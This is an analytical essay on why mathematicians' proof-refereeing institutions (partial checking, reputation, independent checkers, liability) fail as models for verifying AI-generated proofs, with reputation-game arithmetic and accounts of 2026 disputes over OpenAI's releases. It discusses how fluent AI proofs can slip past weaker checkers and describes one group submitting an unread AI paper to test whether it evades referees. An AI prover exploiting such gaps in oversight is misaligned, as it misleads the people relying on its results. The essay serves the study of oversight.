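# Where human proof-checking institutions fail as models for verifying AI provers

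## How mathematicians check proofs and what that checking depends on

A mathematical proof is an argument meant to show that a statement must be true if certain agreed assumptions are. Journals publish a proof after at least one expert has reviewed it. Other mathematicians then build on the result, and many who rely on a theorem never read its proof. They trust it partly because of who wrote it and partly because of what has happened to it since publication. AI systems now write proofs too, but the institutions that check proofs developed around human authors.

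A referee is an expert, usually unpaid and anonymous, whom a journal asks to judge a submitted paper. Suppose a referee receives a forty-page proof from a colleague whose earlier papers have held up. She works through the few places where she expects difficulty and skims the rest. A month later she receives an equally long and polished proof written by an AI model. Whether she can read it the same way depends on what made skimming the first proof reasonable.

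Mathematicians judge a proof partly by who they think wrote it, even when the author is human. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, gave nine mathematicians six arguments and presented them as the work of either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. They judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author, and most accepted those they believed a colleague had written.

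The colleague in the example is a prover, a person or system that produces an argument meant to convince a checker that a claim is true. The referee is a verifier, or checker, which decides whether to accept the argument and can be a person, a program or a model. An AI prover is an AI system acting as a prover. In mathematics, it is a model that writes proofs, in English or in code. Outside mathematics, it can be a model arguing that a piece of software has no security hole, or any AI system that must convince a checker weaker than itself.

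Software can also check proofs. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof as code so that a computer can check every step. The kernel is the small part of the program that finally accepts or rejects the proof. The formal statement is the theorem written in the proof assistant's language, which may differ from the claim the author made in ordinary words. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, explained the advantage of this method in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025). The software checks the logic, and a human reader needs to understand only the technical terms in the statement. The mathematician Timothy Chow noted in *Discussion*, a thread that Kevin Buzzard (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, that the statement may still not be what it seems to be, or Lean itself may have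 a major bug.

### From preprint to use

Authors often post a paper on a public preprint server before a journal has judged it, and many mathematicians get daily alerts of new postings in their subject. The journal's own review is harder to observe. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, reconstructed it from 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors, and from 100 technical reports and 120 shorter opinions he collected. His interviewees spoke mostly about higher-ranked journals, so his account probably makes review at the average journal look better than it is.

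At top journals, the editor first asks senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether the result matters. Greiffenhagen discusses this practice separately in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*. The editor has the proof checked only if their opinion is favourable. In most cases a single technical referee checks it, often a younger mathematician with the patience for the job. Editors defended using one referee because a second would have to repeat all the work.

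The interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours per paper, though some had spent 50 hours, and one remembered about six weeks of doing nothing else. Journals give referees much longer to report. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors, and the 13 who replied allowed about 14 weeks on average for a 20-page paper. A mathematical preprint typically appears more than a year before its journal version, compared with less than half a year in physics.

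Referees rarely find an outright error that sinks a paper. Much more often they find a step they cannot follow, called a gap, and ask the author about it. The author usually supplies the missing argument, but occasionally cannot and withdraws the paper. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he emailed Wiles many questions and got easy answers, until one question exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed while attending Wiles's lectures on the proof. Some doubts remain unresolved. One editor could get nobody to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that specialists distrusted the result but had not found the mistake.

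Publication does not guarantee that a proof is correct either. According to Greiffenhagen, mathematicians typically discover errors when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and often the author is the one who finds them. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. His interviewees made modest claims for refereeing. One said that it "adds a bit of certainty", and almost all trusted a refereed paper more than a preprint.

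### What referees check and what they take on trust

Mathematicians disagree about how thoroughly referees should check proofs. Of the 11 editors who answered this question from Geist and colleagues, six thought referees should check all proofs in detail, five thought checking some was enough, and nobody thought referees could skip them all. One of the six was nonetheless happy to find a referee who checked some. The editors estimated that 52.3% of referees check correctness well, with an average of 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of mid-level journals. These are impressions from 13 people, but other testimony is also critical. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, whom Geist and colleagues quote, believes that most papers in most refereed journals go unrefereed, because the nominal referee reads the introduction and glances at the proofs. In a comment on *Our Days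 Are Numbered* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about AI and mathematics, one reader argued that checking proofs was never the referee's job except for major problems. The post's author replied that nobody at a recent panel on mathematical peer review had suggested leaving proofs unchecked.

No one in these studies watched referees at work, so we don't know what share of papers gets a line-by-line reading. The descriptions Greiffenhagen gathered suggest that even conscientious referees do not normally read this way. They look for the main structure of the argument, skip steps they could carry out themselves, and spend their time on steps they could not. Referees who have worked on a problem before know where to look. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier thought about the question that the difficulty had to be there. Another checked the first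 part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

Referees also check more closely when something looks suspicious. A lemma may conflict with what they know from other papers, or a theorem may look too strong for the methods behind it. The level of detail may also drop suddenly, and one interviewee would then want every word checked. Line Edslev Andersen found the same pattern in her interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarises. Her referees compared results with what they already knew, examined the surprising ones closely and let plausible details pass.

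This way of reading has to cope with steps that authors leave out on purpose. Omitting routine steps is accepted practice, because a proof with every step written out would be too long for anyone to take in. The philosopher Don Fallis, whose work Geist and colleagues discuss, distinguishes steps that an author checked and then omitted for brevity from "untraversed" gaps, which the author never tried to verify directly. Readers cannot easily tell the two apart. Referees catch some untraversed gaps by asking questions, and they rely heavily on the author's good faith. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that authors deliberately leave gaps to get past steps they are unsure of. Mistakes occur where the author sees no problem, and experts in the same field have some idea of where those places are.

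*How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) brings together several experiments on what readers do when they doubt a step in a proof. In one, eight mathematicians judged six to eight arguments each and hesitated over a step 77 times. They wrote out a proof of the step in 15 cases, sketched how a proof might go in 33, and tried examples, sometimes just one, in 19. Of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 43% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to accept a step and read on after trying well-chosen examples, while 28% disagreed.

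Greiffenhagen's interviewees confirmed that referees read known authors less closely. This credit applies only in the field where the author earned it, and referees read more closely when the author writes outside that field. Authors can also get a bad reputation, and the writer of one quick opinion in his collection warned the editor about a possible referee whose own papers lacked detail. An editor told Geist and colleagues that for a well-known author "almost nothing needs be checked", because submitting a correct paper is the author's concern. In the 1970s, the American Mathematical Society tried to hide authors' names from referees and met passionate objections, including that refereeing would become impossible. It returned to the idea in 2022 at two of its journals.

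How common this reliance is remains disputed. In Weber and colleagues' survey of 118 research mathematicians, 72% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof is correct because a journal published it, and 83% agreed that they are very confident in a journal's proof because they trust its author. When asked about their own refereeing, the 54 experienced referees split almost evenly, with 39% saying they draw such confidence from a trusted author and 41% saying they do not.

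Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, thought the larger survey leaned too heavily on junior people, more than half of whom had never refereed. They questioned 243 participants, most of them professors, in workshops at Oberwolfach, a leading research institute in Germany. As a reason to accept a proof, respondents agreed most with having checked it step by step themselves. They agreed moderately with having checked only parts of it, with many others having checked it, and with relying on journals, which came last. A minority accepted only their own verification. Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did, and experienced referees trusted them less than people who had never refereed, though only seven respondents were in that last group. These answers are self-reported, and mathematicians may like to think of themselves as thorough.

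In an experiment also described by Weber and colleagues, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested how mathematicians judge arguments rather than relying on their own accounts of how they do it. They showed 190 mathematicians an argument and asked them to rate its persuasiveness from 0 to 100. Half were told that it came from a textbook by the famous analyst J. E. Littlewood, and they rated it more than 17 points higher than the others did. The argument was not a proof, however, and the effect of the name vanished with genuine deductive proofs, possibly, as the experimenters suggested, because those proofs were simple. If so, a name matters most where checking is difficult, as it usually is for research papers.

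Evidence is mixed on whether referees judge proofs consistently enough that it matters little who reads a paper. In one study, 20 mathematicians read two short number-theory proofs, one that two earlier researchers had judged plainly valid and one they had judged invalid. Fourteen accepted the valid proof and 12 rejected the invalid one. Another study used a calculus argument that swaps a limit and an integral without justifying the swap, which works in that case but not in general. Of 109 mathematicians, 27% called the argument valid, including 50% of the applied mathematicians and 17% of the pure ones. Most of those who called it valid kept their verdict after reading the objection that the swap was unjustified, so they had a different standard for what a proof may leave unsaid and had not merely overlooked the swap.

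Geist and colleagues measured how much referees agreed on whether to accept a submission, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A mathematics conference scored 0.78 and seven theoretical computer science conferences scored between 0.20 and 0.56, while four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. These results offer some reassurance about refereeing in the first two fields, but two referees can agree on whether to accept a paper without either having checked its proof.

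### Five conditions behind partial checking

Partial checking has served mathematics reasonably well. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that large mistakes were uncommon and that mathematicians would eventually find the ones in important papers. Five circumstances beyond the reading itself help explain this: authors have a reputation at stake, they produce proofs slowly, checkers are independent of one another, somebody is liable for errors, and time passes before much depends on a result.

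Concern for their reputation makes mathematicians careful before they submit a paper. An error discovered later can seriously damage a mathematician's standing, and senior mathematicians look down on colleagues who submit doubtful work and leave the journal to find the errors. "If you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?" one of them asked Greiffenhagen. Referees also rely on reputation, reading a new author's paper more closely than an established author's. Riehl imagines receiving a letter in unfamiliar handwriting from Erode, the Indian town Srinivasa Ramanujan came from. Not knowing the author, she would need to study it line by line for hours to tell whether its proof was brilliant or nonsense. G. H. Hardy gave Ramanujan's letter that kind of study in 1913.

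Careful refereeing is practical only while people write papers about as fast as others can read them. One interviewee called refereeing a paper properly "almost as hard as writing your own". Editors already complain of too many papers and too few referees, and one said that the process would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a new PhD's papers get. At eight to ten hours each, a hundred proofs would take a referee 800 to 1,000 hours.

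Independence among checkers matters because any one of them will miss things. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) explains why many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it. Experts differ in background and habits, so they validate the same proof in different ways, and each additional one who finds no error lowers the chance that a substantial error remains. Since most papers get one referee, the additional checkers are mainly the people who read and use the paper afterwards. But *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) lists appeal to the authority of others who have read the proof as one way mathematicians read, alongside line-by-line reading. Readers who simply trust the referee add nothing to the referee's check, so the number of readers can be misleading.

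Unlike the other conditions, liability hardly exists in pure mathematics. Authors are responsible for correctness, and referees share that responsibility more loosely; one interviewee put the author's part at 100% and the referee's at 85%. The penalty for an error is embarrassment rather than a lawsuit, and the harm is usually small. In an online discussion among category theorists, David Michael Roberts said that a mistaken proof might set a postdoc back a couple of years, but that this is not like a bridge falling down. The condition comes from professions that certify things on which other people's money or safety depends. An engineer who approves a structural design, an auditor who signs a company's accounts and a lawyer who gives a formal opinion can all face legal claims or lose the right to practise. The named person or organisation that answers for a result in this way is its signatory.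 Liability becomes relevant once a proof certifies something like the safety of software, and mathematicians' loose sense of responsibility is of little use as a model there.

Time lets the other safeguards work. Greiffenhagen says that repeated use without trouble makes a result more certain, while years alone add nothing if nobody reads the paper. The Clay Mathematics Institute allows time for such use by requiring at least two years after publication, as well as general acceptance, before it awards its million-dollar prizes. A result that thousands of people depend on the week it appears has not been tested in this way.

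### Why people read a human proof differently

In a 2025 talk, Riehl proposed a standard for accepting AI-generated text as proof, which she acknowledged is deliberately higher than the one human authors face. *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (Blanchard, 2025) opened a discussion of her proposal on a category theory forum. As the participants described it, an AI-generated text would count as a proof only if it came with a version checked by a proof assistant and a text in ordinary language, and if human referees had vetted all of it.

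Matteo Capucci, a category theorist, defended the difference in that discussion. Readers can relate to human thinking, he wrote, so when a text looks like the product of a certain line of thought, they assume it is. Readers also trust the people who educated a human author, and mathematicians stake their reputation within a community when they publish. In his view, machines have neither the education nor the reputation, and they produce too much for people to compensate by checking every output by hand. He added that the same unspoken habits of trust cause many of the biases in science, which fits the evidence on how much harder newcomers have to work to be believed.

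Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a related reason on the Lean forum in November 2025. People who find a proof try strategies, compare their work with earlier papers and learn from failed attempts, and some of what they learn shapes how they write, even the order in which they introduce the parts of the argument. A machine-generated proof can be completely correct and pass every test, he wrote, yet lack this "penumbra of additional insight and understanding". Tao was describing what readers gain from a proof, but Riehl cited him in support of a conclusion about reliability. She argued that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears in the paper, so missing arguments can often be supplied, and the theorem is often true even where the written proof contains a mistake.

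Riehl's version matters more for checking. A referee who skips a step assumes that the author could fill it in, which is usually true of a human author. The referee has less reason to assume this of an AI prover. In 2025, every model Riehl asked made the same subtle mistake about infinite-dimensional categories, her own field, inside a clearly written argument. Models have changed quickly since, and a better one may not repeat that error, but a referee could still learn little from fluent prose about whether the skipped steps are sound.

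The person who submits the proof may not be able to help her either. Eric Vergo, a former engineer, spent about 100 hours prompting an AI model to produce more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in algebra. The code compiled, but he told the forum that he was not qualified to judge whether the result was a legitimate proof, since it used objects he had never encountered and techniques he did not understand. Greiffenhagen's editors hold the author responsible because the author knows the paper far better than anyone else, and that reasoning does not apply to a case like Vergo's.

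Chow objected that once someone has properly vetted an argument, its origin should not matter. He later came to think that a double standard might be useful, because mathematicians who see little value in proof assistants may adopt them as a defence against bad machine-written proofs. He remained more worried that human and machine work cannot be cleanly separated. He had sat on a prize committee that honoured a proof resting on a computer algebra notebook, and he had to email an author to get one essential component of it. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about several arguments, and the mathematicians disagreed over whether a computer-assisted one qualified as a proof. Vergo also questioned Tao's contrast, arguing that an AI system working with Lean can store every failed attempt and error message, whereas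 people forget and wipe the blackboard. Tao agreed that such records had been valuable in his work with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions, and in some ways more valuable than the final results.

A stricter rule for AI proofs also depends on people admitting that they used AI. Chow expected that most people would keep silent if disclosure meant months of struggle with a proof assistant. Jason Rute, another participant, had already met a mathematician with a recent doctorate who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and did not want to say so, for fear of being looked down on. A referee who would check AI proofs more strictly may therefore not know which papers a model wrote.

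## Reputation when the prover can be copied and replaced

A referee who skims a colleague's proof relies partly on what the colleague would lose if the proof turned out to be wrong. Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which people remember how someone behaved and treat them accordingly in later dealings. In this theory, reputation keeps a prover honest under certain conditions, and an AI model meets few of them.

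### What a good name is worth

Suppose that a mathematician could gain G by publishing a proof that does not hold up. G might be a job or a prize, or only the three weeks she saves by not checking a lemma. Her good name is worth v to her every year. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to next year compared with this one. If somebody exposes the false proof, she loses v next year, v the year after, and so on. The weighted total is δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which adds up to δv/(1−δ). Exposure is not certain, so she multiplies this total by p, the chance of detection. She does better to stay honest as long as

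G < p·δv/(1−δ)

Let v = 1, so the unit is one year of reputation. With δ = 0.95, her future reputation is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19. If half of all false proofs are discovered (p = 0.5), the right-hand side is 9.5, so a false proof is worth the risk only if it gains her more than nine and a half years of reputation. If hardly anyone reads the paper and p is only 0.05, a gain of one year is enough. The formula leaves out that most mathematicians also care about being right.

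The condition comes from the economics of firms. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies sellers of goods whose quality buyers cannot judge before they pay. A seller keeps its promises only if the present value of the future profits it would lose exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. A seller that only covers its costs has no such profits to lose, so it always cheats. The paper assumes that every buyer learns of the cheating by the next period and that a seller who is caught cannot return to the same industry under a new name.

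A language model that retains nothing after answering a request has no later period in which a lost reputation could matter to it. With δ = 0.01, the right-hand side falls to about 0.005, and with δ = 0 any gain exceeds it. The value of v is also unclear, since a model has no salary or invitations to lose. Giving the model a memory would not be enough, because exposure would also have to leave it worse off, and that prospect would have to affect its behaviour.

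Models are also introduced and replaced quickly. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026, and announced on September 21 that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Nobody had a record of that model's errors to use in judging those results.

Scale weakens the restraint further. At an interest rate of 5%, Klein and Leffler's argument works only if a cheating seller increases its output by no more than 20 times what it would have sold honestly. No mathematician could write 20 extra years' worth of papers before the first false one was discovered, but an AI prover could easily pass that limit, because its developer can run as many copies as it has computers for.

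### Names that cost nothing to change

Klein and Leffler's assumption that cheaters cannot change their names fails on the internet, where a new account is free. Friedman and Resnick (1999) model this case in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round. Everyone can see the past actions recorded under each name.

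If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because the others punish a defector in the next round. If players can change names freely, a defector can return as a newcomer with a clean record. Cooperation then survives only if newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players defect against them some of the time. This makes cheating unprofitable, because a player who abandons a bad name is treated as a newcomer again, but it also penalizes honest newcomers. If a fraction α of players is new each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2−α), a loss of about 1% when α is 2% and about 14% when α is 25%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

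Mathematics has dues too, since referees read a newcomer's papers more closely. A human author faces this scrutiny once, early in a career that may last 40 years. Every new model version is a newcomer, so α is high in a field that relies on AI provers. The scrutiny also burdens the wrong party. A young mathematician who faces a suspicious referee waits longer and answers more questions, and so would not want to start again under another name. When the newcomer is a model, the burden falls on the referee, who spends hours on the extra checking. Distrusting every new version may still be sensible, but it does not discourage developers from releasing careless ones unless they have to do the checking or pay for it.

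### Deterring the author and informing the reader

Friedman and Resnick mention in a footnote that they treat reputation as a motive for good behaviour, not as a signal of skill. *Reputation feedback and trust in online platforms* distinguishes two corresponding problems for buyers. A seller may hide an existing defect, as when an Airbnb host knows that the flat is faulty, or may lower the quality through unobserved actions, which economists call moral hazard. Reputation helps with both problems because it deters people who could choose to behave badly and informs others about what they are likely to get.

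Reputation can deter a prover only if the prover has a future and something to lose. It can inform us about a prover as long as past results predict later ones, and copying helps with this. Every copy of a model version has the same parameters, the numbers fixed by training, so a fault in one copy's proof is evidence about all of them. We learn little about a mathematician's colleagues from her mistake.

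Copies also build up a record much faster than a person can. A mathematician with a true error rate of almost one in ten would still have about a 5% chance of publishing 30 papers in which readers found no error, even if they checked every paper perfectly. If checkers found no error in 3,000 proofs by one model version, the same calculation would put the upper limit on its error rate at about one in a thousand. The model's record would be stronger evidence of a low error rate than the mathematician's, although the model has no reason to protect it.

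That calculation holds only under conditions that are easy to break. The 3,000 proofs must be a random sample of the kind of problem the reader cares about, and the model must run with the same instructions and the same amount of computation each time. The checkers must also catch the errors, since missing half of them would halve the apparent error rate. Finally, the record covers only one version of the model, and retraining may remove an old weakness and add a new one, whereas people's habits carry over from one decade to the next.

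Models also tend to repeat their errors. Every model Riehl asked made the same mistake about her field. A repeated error is easier to look for once someone has found it, but until then it may be in hundreds of papers.

### A hundred papers a day from one source

Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, writes in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) that he would not rely on an AI system that produced 100 research papers a day, even if 99 were entirely correct. Readers judge human papers by clues such as the quality of the exposition, the use of standard techniques, the treatment of edge cases and the plausibility of the claim. When one source writes everything, he argues, readers cannot use these clues to tell the papers apart and must treat each one "with equal suspicion".

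If he is right about the clues, the arithmetic supports his argument. If one of 100 papers is bad, a reader who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and needs to check 95 for a 95% chance. Errors also accumulate when results build on one another. If a theorem rests on 69 earlier papers and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 69 are correct is only about 50%.

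Kontorovich anticipated the objection that 99% reliability may be better than that of the published literature. He answered with a remark by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on proof assistants, that a person writes what they believe to be true, while a language model writes what is plausible. This is a good reason to doubt an AI prover whose reliability nobody has measured, but a weaker one if the prover has a measured error rate of 1%, because that rate already includes the errors that come from writing what is plausible. Such errors may still be harder to find than honest mistakes, which would make the measured rate too low.

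His claim about the clues is only partly convincing. Exposition does depend on the writer, and a model's prose may be equally polished in every paper. But whether a theorem conflicts with known results, or looks too strong for its method, depends on the theorem, and human referees already use both signs. Suppose a reader uses these signs to pick out ten suspicious papers from 100, and the one flawed paper is among them 80% of the time. Each of the ten then has an 8% chance of being wrong, and each of the other 90 has a chance of about 0.2%. The reader has learned a lot about which papers to doubt, even though they all came from one source.

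Evidence from one conference shows that polished writing has become a weak clue to a paper's quality. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six were bad enough to reject without sending them to outside reviewers, but the other six were much harder to detect. Experts gave one of those six positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance. The conference's rules let the committee decide whether to read past the first ten pages, so a paper could pass even if only its opening was good.

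Kontorovich also argued that better accuracy would not help, because any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable. That goes too far, since at 99.999% accuracy the theorem that rests on 69 papers has about one chance in 1,450 of resting on a false one, and mathematicians already rely on a literature that contains errors. He wanted instead an AI system that writes ten papers a year, each with a formal proof and a formal statement he can read. Developers now have to choose between volume and formal proof less than he expected. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October 2026, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. A formal proof is a better guide than any clue in the prose to which papers from the same source to trust, provided that its statement matches the paper's claim.

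### Records, training and lasting identities

The most direct replacement for the information in an author's name is a measured record for each model version. Scientific American's *AI gets a C on its hardest math test yet* describes First Proof, an early effort by leading mathematicians to produce such measurements by testing models on research problems. In its pilot round in February 2026, companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, so a public model's score was a poor guide to what a company might announce. In the first official round, models proved useful for research but deeply flawed.

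Developers' own releases could supply much larger records if they included failures. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), made up of nine senior researchers including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, asks for this in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). For each result, it wants the laboratory to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants a laboratory that releases many results at once to say how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

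OpenAI's October release partly met these requests. Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, but that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs. The solution rate of about 9% measures how often the model succeeds, but a reader judging a proof needs to know what share of announced proofs are wrong. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, and noted that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. Together these are less than 5% of the 372 problems, but few people could have read much of the material in four days, so the real share may be higher.

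Penalties in training work differently from deterrence, although they resemble it. During training, a grading program or a person scores the model's attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that low-scoring attempts become rarer. The penalty takes effect before anyone uses the model. The model does not compare a gain with a future loss when it writes a proof, so the formula does not describe what happens. Training can make false proofs rare, but only those the grader recognises, and training against a checker causes other problems.

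Kretschmer came across a SODA submission that had been written entirely by a language model, as the people who submitted it admitted, along with the fact that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human referees. They planned to train their model on the referees' comments, so criticism that would embarrass a human author would instead be used to improve the next attempt.

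Friedman and Resnick proposed a remedy for easily replaced names that could work for AI agents. A trusted intermediary issues each person only one identifier per setting, such as an auction site. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the identifier without learning which one the person uses. Players then distrust anyone without such an identifier, and cooperation returns to the level it reaches with permanent names.

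For AI provers, it is hard to decide what the identifier should be attached to. If each copy had its own, a new copy could start with a clean record minutes after an identical one had failed. An identifier for each model version avoids this and gives readers a record they can look up. But a developer can retrain a model slightly and call it a new version, so the identifier must also lead back to the developer, who then has something to lose.

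An entry fee for each new name is simpler, but Friedman and Resnick showed why it fails when some players are much richer than others. In their example, a player stays for ten rounds on average and can earn at most about 10 in total, while cheating once brings an extra 1. If a wealthy player feels only a hundredth of any fee, the fee must be at least 100 to deter him. Poorer players then stay away, because the fee is far more than they could earn. Similarly, a submission fee large enough to matter to a large AI company would exclude most doctoral students.

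### When a developer's name is at stake

Unlike its models, an AI company has a future, a name it cannot easily change and a lot to lose. A fault in one model affects the company's reputation for all of them. The company also has a lot to gain. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with Kontorovich saying that a human with the same achievement would have won "an instant Fields Medal". Such publicity comes on the day of an announcement, before any corrections.

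OpenAI's reputation with mathematicians has been tested several times. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers. Researchers at rival companies mocked the claim, and Weil deleted his post.

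In August 2026, mathematicians complained about how OpenAI had credited earlier work used in new results. The company had announced ten advances by its Astra model and said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University found that the proof about packing spheres in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, but presented it as original. He called the practice systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that the key step of another result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, but that the company had not cared enough about accuracy in its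 publicity. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement.

Criticism grew in September, when 25 Fields medallists declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). In the same week, according to Сизов (2026), in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of pressing him not to name a co-author from its competitor Anthropic, and OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after criticism from researchers there. The company then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they instead set up AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group. One member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, traced its origin to OpenAI's response to the medallists' statement. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed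 to join AGMAI*, added that the group had signed nothing that limits what it may say in public.

Pressure from mathematicians therefore changed the company's conduct only partly. AGMAI opened its recommendations of September 29 by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. A week later OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, which an internal model had produced. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) said that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central premise and urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". 吕 (2026), in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI，呼吁数学家停止合作*, reported that Terence Tao had reposted the statement on his blog and that OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. According to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, more than a thousand mathematicians have pledged not to work for AI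 companies and to avoid using their models.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships with AI companies, guided by the mathematical community, rather than a boycott. It gives the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met two weeks after AHM's call.

In all of these disputes, mathematicians objected mainly to exaggeration, missing credit or the manner of release, rather than to a false theorem. Judging by the formula, one reason may be that such faults are easy to detect. Bloom knew what his own website meant by "open", and Miller could recognise his own argument, so p was high. But a wrong lemma deep inside a long proof may go unnoticed for years. A developer's reputation therefore protects readers better against misleading announcements than against subtle errors.

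It is also unclear how much of a developer's v mathematicians control, since most of its customers are not mathematicians and may never hear of these disputes. *Mathematicians need to act* (tasmin, 2026), written by a Caltech doctoral student after the August results, argued that the companies still need mathematicians to validate proofs, certify write-ups and lend prestige. It proposed, among other things, that mathematicians refuse to verify proofs for the companies. That might reduce what a company gains from its results, but it would also lower p, because fewer experts would be looking for mistakes.

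### A person who signs

If neither the model nor its developer can take an author's place, a person can take responsibility for the proof, as most mathematical organisations have asked. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) states that responsibility for correctness, and for complete and accurate citations, remains exclusively with the human authors, and that automated systems should receive neither credit nor responsibility. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

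The declaration also asks authors to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources they used, and to provide formal proofs where feasible. It says results should keep appearing in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role. It calls on professional organisations to hold automated results to standards that fit the risks, for example by requiring a human description of the central arguments, formal verification or an outside review before submission. It also says companies that work with mathematicians should meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of one another. The declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, so this last demand depends on the companies' goodwill.

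Journals had already adopted similar rules on authorship. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, stated that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Authors who use one must say so and remain responsible for the whole paper. That year, *Nature* also refused to accept language models as authors.

Such rules are hard to enforce. SODA 2027 required authors to disclose their use of AI, but Kretschmer found the policy too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who did disclose gave enough detail to help a reviewer. A signature proves little by itself, since some authors had never read their own submission. Reviewing was anonymous, so referees could not take the authors' names into account.

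A human who signs AI proofs has a future reputation to lose, but the formula shows why she may still not read what she signs. Suppose that she signs without reading, that 1% of the proofs are wrong, that half of the errors are discovered, and that one discovered error would destroy her reputation. With the earlier values, her expected loss per signature is 0.01 × 0.5 × 19 = 0.095 years of reputation, or about five weeks. If the model improves until only one proof in a thousand is wrong, the loss falls to three or four days. Checking a long paper carefully may be a greater burden to her than that. As the model improves, she therefore has less reason to read its proofs, and her signature then gives a reader little more information than the model's own record does.

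A signatory who takes her responsibility seriously can sign only as many proofs as she can understand. AGMAI bases its recommendations on this limit. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual rules apply, and she should post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody yet understands the paper, the laboratory should formalise the proof as far as possible, state clearly which parts it has not formalised, and deposit the paper in a repository that it does not control and that records later changes. The laboratory should also help pay for the work of understanding the proof, and existing non-profit institutions should decide how to spend the money.

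## Legal liability for a wrong proof

An engineer who approves a building without reading the plans risks her savings and her licence, because the law holds her liable for harm to people who relied on her signature, while a mathematician who signs an AI proof without reading it risks embarrassment. Liability can therefore make a signatory careful even if she does not mind what her colleagues think. How careful she is depends on what she owns and how likely a court is to make her pay.

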